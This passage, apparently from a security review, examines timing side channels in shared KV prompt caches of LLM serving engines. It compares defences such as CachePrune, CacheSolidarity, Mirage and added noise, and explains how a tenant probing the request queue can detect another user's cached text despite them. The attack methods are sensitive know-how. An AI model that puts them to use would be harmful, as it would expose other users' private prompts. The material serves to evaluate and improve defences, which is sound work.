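The KV cache for the leaflet still depends on everything before it, including the name. CachePrune therefore recomputes the quarter of each piece's tokens that depended most on text outside the piece. It reuses the cached values for the other three quarters, which depend mainly on the piece's own text but were computed with the name in the prompt. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on answer quality and found a small loss, with scores of 0.28 instead of 0.30 and 0.23 instead of 0.25 on two datasets, and no change on a third. They did not test whether the reused values could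 carry private information into another user's reply.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, CachePrune produced the first token 2.4 to 4.5 times sooner than a server that reused nothing, even from the same user, so the speed-up isn't evidence of an advantage over separate caches. The test also used pairs of prompts that were identical except for the sensitive words, so 56–95% of the text came from the cache. In a separate test on real chat logs, Wu and colleagues turned off the privacy protection and compared CachePrune with three methods that share fixed-size chunks. CachePrune reused 30–50% of the text and the others 3–25%, but its replies started only 15–20% sooner than those of the best alternative.

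An attacker with unlimited guesses directly recovered none of the words that the detector had marked, because the engine is designed never to share them. Inferring the marked words from the surrounding text gave an exact match for 2.2% of them and an approximate match for 6.4%. The protection depends on the detector, since CachePrune shares any private word that the detector misses. When Wu and colleagues made the detector miss up to 20% of the private words, direct recovery rose accordingly.

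In its strictest setting, CachePrune treats everything the user types as private and shares only system prompts and retrieved documents. Sun and Xiao point out that the retrieved documents depend on the private question. A cache hit on a leaflet about a rare illness would suggest that somebody had recently asked about it, even if the question itself stayed private.

### Recording who wrote each block

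CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, labels each block with the user who first wrote it and a flag showing whether anyone else has reused it. It does not examine the text. The design is based on the idea that an attacker has to follow another user's text past the point where the two users' prompts would normally diverge.

Suppose User 1 sends a form with two blocks of public wording and a third block containing a name. User 2 sends the same form with a different name. CacheSolidarity lets User 2 reuse the first two blocks and flags the second, because someone other than its author has used it. If User 3 then sends the form with a guess at User 1's name, reuse stops after the second block whether or not the guess is right. Users 1 and 2 can still reuse their own versions of the third block, and everyone can share the public wording.

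This adds about 0.007 milliseconds to a request and 32 bytes to each stored block, far less than running a second language model. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than with separate caches. On average, CacheSolidarity came within 5–10% of full sharing. They built their workloads by varying how often ten simulated users repeated their own text and one another's. When users repeated only their own text, CacheSolidarity was no faster than separate caches. At the other extreme, users never repeated their own text, so separate caches had no hits. Alibaba's production traffic was much closer to the first case, so most services should expect a smaller gain.

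Harmless requests also lose some cache reuse. If two long prompts share an opening and then diverge, the flag at that point stops a third user from reusing the rest of either one, even if it is public. Sun and Xiao found another loss in the published code, which didn't clear a flag when the engine reused the memory for a different block. Old flags then blocked reuse for unrelated requests at random until they added a one-line fix.

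By design, CacheSolidarity can't protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag. It also can't stop the first person who reuses a block, because it flags the block only afterwards. Pennas and colleagues estimate that 0.01–1.35% of prompts in four public collections have a secret in the first block, and that an attacker would guess 1.5–5% correctly on the first attempt. The system protected about 96% of prompts with secrets, compared with 97% for their version of SafeKV.

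The estimate for first attempts assumes an attacker who guesses missing words with a general-purpose model. Someone who already has the text needs only one attempt, so the first-use gap leaves the membership question almost as easy to answer as before, unless another user has already triggered the flag. The flags also depend on what other people have sent, and Sun and Xiao later showed that an attacker could read them. For services that can't accept any leak, Pennas and colleagues recommend fully separating users' caches.

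## Hiding cache hits, and a proof of its limit

Separate caches prevent the leak by giving up reuse between users. A provider could instead keep one shared cache and delay the hits until they look like misses. A hit saved about 117 milliseconds in Addagada's measurements, so a server could hold the finished token for that long while using the GPU for other requests. Gu and colleagues, who suggested delaying hits, pointed out that the provider would still save the computation, although the sender would no longer get a faster response.

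### Noisy clocks, fixed schedules and triplicate machines

The idea of blurring time predates cloud computing. Hu (1992) described fuzzy time, which Digital Equipment Corporation built into a security kernel for its VAX computers. Several processors in these machines shared one route to memory, the bus, and a program could tell from the speed of its own memory requests whether another processor was using it. A malicious program with access to secret files could therefore send at least 1,000 bits per second to a program without access by alternately flooding the bus and leaving it idle. Fuzzy time held back interrupts and incoming data until the next tick of a random clock, which came every 20 milliseconds on average. Without a better clock, the receiving program could take about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000.

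Hu put the remaining leak at less than ten bits per second. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, objected that this figure came from measuring the speed of an attack. Such a measurement gives only a lower bound, since a better attack might extract more. Gray tried to calculate the true maximum and could not. Trostle (1993) later modelled a fuzzy-time system with the VAX's settings and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

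Fuzzy time used only 5–6% of processor capacity, but Gray noted that its developers had not analysed the effect on response times. A request to a disk had to wait for one tick, and the answer had to wait for another. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, revisited the idea for cloud computers, where it can work because the hypervisor supplies a virtual machine's clocks. A customer of a model service, however, times replies on their own computer, so the server can only control when the replies leave.

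Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, describe predictive mitigation, which releases outputs on a schedule set in advance. If the schedule allows 100 milliseconds, answers that are ready after 30 and 90 milliseconds are both released at 100. An answer that takes 130 milliseconds misses its slot, which leaks some information, so the system switches to a slower schedule that it is less likely to miss. The designer can set any limit on the total leak, but a tighter limit makes the system slower. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, extended the method to servers with many clients, where the predictions can use any information that is already public.

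StopWatch, a system for cloud computers, limits a victim's effect on timings without having to know what the normal timings would have been. It runs three copies of every virtual machine, each beside a different set of neighbours, and shows all three the median of their timings. At most one copy can share a machine with a particular victim. If an event takes 10 and 12 milliseconds on the other two copies, the median lies between 10 and 12 whatever the third copy measures. Li, Gao and Reiter (2013), in *Mitigating Access-Driven Timing Channels in Clouds using StopWatch*, preferred this to random noise because the designer of a noise source has to choose its size without knowing how the program would have run if the victim had been absent. In one of their examples, an observer needed almost 100 times as many observations to detect the victim with StopWatch as without it.

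StopWatch made network-heavy programs up to 2.8 times slower and computation up to 2.3 times slower, and it did all the work three times. A prompt cache is meant to avoid repeating work, so this overhead would far exceed what the cache saves.

### Noise in a simulation

A server can also hide cache hits by adding random delay, which needs neither a schedule nor extra copies. In August 2026, Addagada tested this in simulation as one component of KVGov, a system that relies mainly on salts. A simulated hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50. The simulated PromptPeek attack always succeeded against an unprotected cache. When the server added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the attack succeeded 0.3% or 0.5% of the time (the paper gives both figures). The noise had no effect on a simulated InputSnatch attack, which still succeeded every time because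 it read the state of the cache directly instead of timing responses. Providers that report how many tokens came from the cache give real observers similar access.

The result for PromptPeek is also weaker than it looks. The simulated attacker succeeded only by closely matching a whole pattern of timings, and learning about a single text is easier. With a gap of 45 milliseconds and noise of 20 milliseconds, one timing gives an advantage of 2Φ(45/40) − 1, or 0.74, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

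### Mirage

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) proposed a more selective defence that delays replies only when somebody seems to be guessing. They reason that a reply that shows only whether a guess was a hit or a miss carries at most one bit, so recovering a 20-bit secret takes at least 20 requests. (A precise timing can carry somewhat more, because it also shows how far the match extends.) Each of those requests has to try a new continuation of the same opening text, which ordinary users rarely do.

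Mirage counts the new continuations that each signed-in user sends after a sensitive opening. By default, the first one gets a normal, fast reply. A second one soon afterwards puts the opening into what Yan and Zhang call lockdown, which ends after a quiet period. During lockdown, the engine still uses the shared cache and runs at full speed, but a gateway holds each reply under that opening until a slow miss would have arrived. The gateway sets this time from the 97th percentile of recent miss times, plus a margin, so hits and nearly all misses are released after the same wait.

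Mirage delays every token of a reply by the same amount. If it delayed only the first, the engine would keep producing tokens in the meantime, and they would arrive in a burst that revealed the delay. Mirage also shuffles replies to simultaneous guesses so that their order reveals nothing. Yan and Zhang tried a version with less delay, which disguised hits as typical misses instead of slow ones. It added an average of 10 milliseconds instead of 35, but a classifier trained to tell hits from misses scored 0.67, compared with 0.53 for the slower version, where 0.5 is guessing.

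Yan and Zhang tested three published attacks on models with 1.8, 8 and 14 billion parameters. One attack recovered 92.4% of its targets from the 14-billion-parameter model without protection and 0.2% with Mirage. The attack based on the order of replies succeeded 68–82% of the time on the three models without Mirage and never with it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, someone opening a sensitive text for the first time waited 150 milliseconds with Mirage, about the same as with no defence, and would have waited 417 milliseconds if the server had delayed every sensitive request.

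Mirage also comes with a proof that, in lockdown, an observer's advantage from one reply is no greater than the total variation distance between the release times of hits and misses. The proof doesn't show that this distance is small, so Yan and Zhang estimated it with classifiers. They put it at about 0.06, which would mean at least 17 requests for each bit. They acknowledge that a classifier can give only a lower bound on the distance, which is also Gray's objection to the tests of fuzzy time.

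Some of the paper's own tests found more leakage. A classifier that used the gaps between tokens scored 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model. The conversion that gave 0.06 would turn this into 0.26 bits per request, or about four requests per bit. Some of the excess may be due to chance, because the scoring method counts a deviation in either direction as success.

The guarantee does not cover the first request, which matters most to an observer who already has the text. Yan and Zhang give the example of two doctors who open the same patient's record. Mirage keeps a separate count for each doctor, so neither triggers a lockdown by accident. But if the second doctor's first request is fast, it reveals that somebody else has opened the record recently. An operator can delay first requests too, but this adds the 417-millisecond wait.

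### Savings that reach the whole queue

All these prompt-cache proposals disguise the reply to the request that hit the cache. In *Where the Savings Go*, published the same month as *Mirage*, Sun and Xiao examined what happens to the time that a hit saves.

Suppose four requests are waiting and each needs 100 milliseconds of GPU time. They finish after 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds. If the first is a cache hit and needs only 30 milliseconds, the others finish after 130, 230 and 330. The server can hide the hit by holding the first reply until 100 milliseconds have passed, but the other three replies still arrive 70 milliseconds early, which shortens the waiting by 210 milliseconds in total. Anyone with a request further back in the queue can notice the difference, even if their request is unrelated to the cached text.

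This happens because serving engines don't pause between steps while work is waiting. When Sun and Xiao sent 16 requests behind one with 1,024 cached tokens, all 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier than they would have behind a cache miss. Replies already in progress sped up too.

Very small cache hits can have a large effect, because the saved work can let a later request fit into an earlier step. In one test on an idle server, a hit on a single block of 16 tokens made most of the later requests finish about 156 milliseconds sooner, the length of a full step. The timing of the reply to the request that hit the cache barely changed, and measuring it gave an advantage of only 0.07, compared with 0.987 for timing the requests behind it.

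Idle servers are the easiest to observe, so Sun and Xiao also replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on one GPU running vLLM and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each trial, a simulated victim sent either the text being tested for or an equally long text that nobody else had. The observer controlled only a few ordinary accounts. At loads up to half the server's capacity, a single probe detected texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. Most earlier attacks timed the probe's own reply. At a quarter and half of capacity, that method had an advantage of only −0.03 to 0.19 for the 1,024-token text, because ordinary traffic drowned out the signal that the delay defences try to hide.

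These figures come from a second run and a third, which repeated the second with every setting fixed in advance. A design flaw in the first run had lowered the advantage for 256-token texts to as little as 0.50. Each condition had 37 to 66 trials, so an advantage of 1.00 means no errors in a few dozen attempts. Results were similar with a second traffic recording of mostly short requests and with a mixture-of-experts model.

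Cache hits were harder to detect in other set-ups. With four servers and a router that favours the server holding the matching text, the advantage was 0.90 to 0.98 for texts of 4,096 tokens but 0.60 to 0.71 for texts of 1,024. When the router ignored the cache, a single probe at half load gave 0.11, because the probe usually went to a different server from the victim's request. Such a router also loses most of the benefit of the cache, for the same reason. Larger GPUs process more tokens in each step by default, so the shortest text an observer can detect is longer.

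The method also fails near full load. At three quarters of capacity the advantage varied between 0.66 and 0.98, and at 90% the recorded traffic and the observer's own requests overloaded the server. Most failures occurred because the server had already deleted the victim's text to make room. A provider that promises to keep cached prompts for a minimum time, as OpenAI now does, removes this accidental protection.

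### How far to trust a positive reading

Even with an advantage of 0.98, a positive result can be unreliable if few of the candidate texts are in the cache. At up to half load, Sun and Xiao's observer answered "cached" in 732 of 733 trials where the text was cached and in one of 782 where it was not. Given one error in 782 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.61% at 95% confidence, and they used that upper bound.

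Suppose the observer tests 1,000 texts, ten of which are in the cache. The observer finds all ten and gets up to six false alarms from the other 990, so a positive reading is right at least 10/16, or 62%, of the time. If only one text is in the cache, there are still up to six false alarms, and that minimum falls to 1/7, or 14%. With the measured false-alarm rate of about 0.13%, the figures would be 89% and 44%.

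The false-alarm rate rose to 2.5–2.9% when replies passed through a gateway that encrypts traffic, as they do on nearly every commercial service. Sun and Xiao did not isolate the cause. If ten of 1,000 tested texts were cached, that rate would produce 25 to 29 false alarms, and at most 29% of positive readings would be correct.

Testing many candidates also fills the cache with the observer's own guesses. Sun and Xiao tested a search application that retrieves passages from 48 Wikipedia articles and adds them to the prompt. The observer, who knew when the victim asked a question, identified which of four passages the application had retrieved first in 85–97% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But they estimated that the observer would wrongly report one of the other three passages as cached at a rate of 1.9–2.8%, partly because earlier tests had put those passages in the cache.

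### Retesting the defences

Several of the proposed defences had no working implementation. Sun and Xiao therefore tested the best possible version of hiding a hit, in which the reply to the probe looks exactly like a miss and the engine's schedule stays the same. The table gives the attacker's remaining advantage under this and four other defences.

| Defence | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|
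| Perfect disguise of the reply that hit the cache | 0.96–0.99 on vLLM and SGLang |
| KVGov's noise, added to every reply | 0.987–1.00 up to half load |
| CacheSolidarity, with a bug fixed | 0.98 for the first reuse of a text; 0.97–0.98 from its flags |
| Predictive mitigation, most cautious setting, idle server | Below 0.1 for 1,024 and 4,096 tokens |
| A fixed finishing time for every step, with a safety margin | From nothing detectable to 0.98, depending on the margin |

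Noise fails because its designers sized it to cover the gap between one hit and one miss, but an observer with many requests in the queue sees the same shift in all of them and can average the noise away. If each reply gets a random delay with a standard deviation of 69 milliseconds, the average over 16 replies has a standard deviation of about 17 milliseconds, and a shift of 69 milliseconds stands out. To cut the observer's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to add delays averaging 9 to 16 times the shift, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply. A different statistical analysis of the same replies would have required delays averaging 38 times the shift. Rounding the release times does not solve the problem either, because a shift can still move a reply to the previous permitted time.

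CacheSolidarity's flags created a new leak. A flag changes how much of a later request can hit the cache, so an observer can infer what the victim sent. Sun and Xiao did not attack SafeKV or CachePrune, systems that share only text they classify as harmless, but they point out that the text those systems share remains as easy to detect as before.

Predictive mitigation hid the longer texts, but cache hits then arrived 10 to 12 milliseconds later on average than with separate caches. Under ordinary traffic, it brought the leakage bound down to 0.1 in only two of eight cases, and in those two, replies arrived more than half a second later than with separate caches. An operator would do better to turn off cache sharing.

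Fixed finishing times did not reliably hide cache hits. A hit leaves the GPU idle for a moment, and a GPU that has just been idle runs faster, so the GPU missed fewer deadlines after a hit than after a miss. A 5% margin hid this in the first test. In a repetition with slightly different calibration, margins of 3%, 5% and 7% still left the attacker with advantages of 0.19 to 0.57, because the timer that released the results overshot by an amount that depended on how long the GPU had been idle. The difference in overshoot averaged about 10 microseconds.

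### Why a visible benefit is a signal

Sun and Xiao also proved a limit that applies to any defence. Let ε be the largest advantage that customers within the provider's rate limits can get in testing whether another account sent a particular text. If k other accounts have sent the text, a tenant can gain at most on the order of k × ε from it.

The proof treats the tenant who benefits from a cache hit as a possible observer. Suppose Alice, Carol and Dan have all sent a text that Bob is about to send. Bob is a customer like any other, so replacing the text in Alice's requests with an equally long one that nobody else has can change the probabilities of what he observes by at most ε. Doing the same for Carol and then Dan adds at most ε each time. Bob's request is now a miss, because nobody else has sent the text. The probabilities of what Bob observes with and without the shared text therefore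 differ by at most 3ε.

Suppose the service gives up on any request after ten seconds. With ε at 0.01, the three other senders can shorten Bob's average wait by at most 10 × 3 × 0.01, or 0.3 seconds. Conversely, if Bob saves an average of two seconds because of a text that only Alice has sent, somebody can test for Alice's text with an advantage of at least 0.2.

Bob can benefit from sharing only through something he observes, such as a faster reply or a smaller bill. If ε is zero, nothing he observes depends on what other people sent, so his gain is zero however many people have sent the text. The provider can still save GPU time and energy, because those savings need not show up in what any customer observes.

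The bound is less restrictive for popular texts. If 100 accounts have sent the same instructions, the bound in the ten-second example allows a gain of up to ten seconds at the same ε, so it imposes no restriction. The theorem does not show that a provider can achieve this in practice, but it does not rule out a system that shares very common text while revealing little about any one sender, as random thresholds do in cloud storage.

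The theorem holds however the provider schedules requests or checks identities, so a cleverer scheduler cannot get around it. ε covers the worst case, including times when the observer has the server almost to themselves, and a provider might reasonably accept a larger leak that appears only in rare conditions. The theorem leaves open whether a provider could pass the benefit to customers with very high rate limits while hiding it from everyone else.

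### What perfect hiding costs

A server could in principle share a cache with zero leakage by simulating its scheduler as if every hit on another customer's text were a miss. The real engine would still reuse the cached work, but it would hold every reply, refusal and bill until its simulated time. Every customer would then have the same experience as with separate caches.

The provider doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so to be safe it has to pad every step that might contain a hit, whether or not it does. Suppose it can predict the length of a 156-millisecond step to within 0.77%, or 1.2 milliseconds. A hit on 1,024 tokens saves about 68 milliseconds, and on a fully loaded server the padding would use that up in 57 steps, or about nine seconds. Sun and Xiao put the break-even time for a single hit of this size between 0.4 and 50 seconds, depending on how accurate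 the predictions are. More hits reduce the padding per hit, but the padding still takes capacity from customers, while the saving is idle GPU time that the provider can use only to save energy or for work that never delays a reply.

The proof of zero leakage covers only a single engine and requires batch-invariant code. None of the theorems covers mixture-of-experts models, which is a large gap because the leading open models are of this kind. Sun and Xiao's observer read one of these models almost as well as a standard model, with advantages of 0.948 to 1.00 at up to half load.

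They also found a leak that delaying hits would not address. Some newer models combine two kinds of attention, and vLLM handles the cache for each kind separately. With one such model, a request that hit nothing took 11 to 25 milliseconds longer if another account had cached a text with the same beginning, so a slower reply revealed the other user's activity.

### What Mirage's guarantee covers

Mirage can guarantee a small leak and let users keep most of the benefit of sharing without contradicting the theorem, because the two results define a leak differently. Sun and Xiao count everything a customer can observe about all their requests, whereas Yan and Zhang's guarantee covers only the replies to requests that continue a sensitive text, and only during lockdown.

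Outside lockdown, Mirage lets a user's first request benefit fully from what others have sent, which cuts the wait from about 417 milliseconds to 150. The theorem implies that such a large gain must come with a large leak, and here the fast reply reveals that the text was in the cache. Yan and Zhang openly accept this because they aim to stop someone from recovering an unknown text by guessing, and a single guess at a long secret will almost certainly be wrong.

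During lockdown, users whose replies Mirage delays gain nothing directly from cache hits. But Mirage leaves the GPU's schedule unchanged, so the time saved by those hits still shortens the queue, which Yan and Zhang present as one of its main strengths. In a test near full capacity, with 64 users sharing one sensitive text, the time to first token was 611 milliseconds with Mirage, 1,858 with separate caches and 542 with no defence. By Sun and Xiao's definition, that shorter wait is a benefit customers can see, and therefore a signal.

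Sun and Xiao's perfect disguise is a stronger version of what Mirage does to a reply in lockdown, since it removes even the difference that Yan and Zhang measured. The requests behind it still gave an advantage of at least 0.96. Mirage would probably fail the same test, although nobody has published such a test of it. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, and Yan and Zhang's own classifiers examined only the replies to the guesses.

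Neither group has shown that an observer could use the queue to reconstruct an unknown text from a busy server. Sun and Xiao claim only to detect whether a known text is there. Mirage may therefore still be useful against the piece-by-piece attacks that its developers tested, particularly in a service where knowing that somebody opened a document is harmless. Sun and Xiao advise providers that cannot accept even that to give each trust domain its own salt, and would allow sharing between domains only as an explicit option, with customers told what it may reveal.
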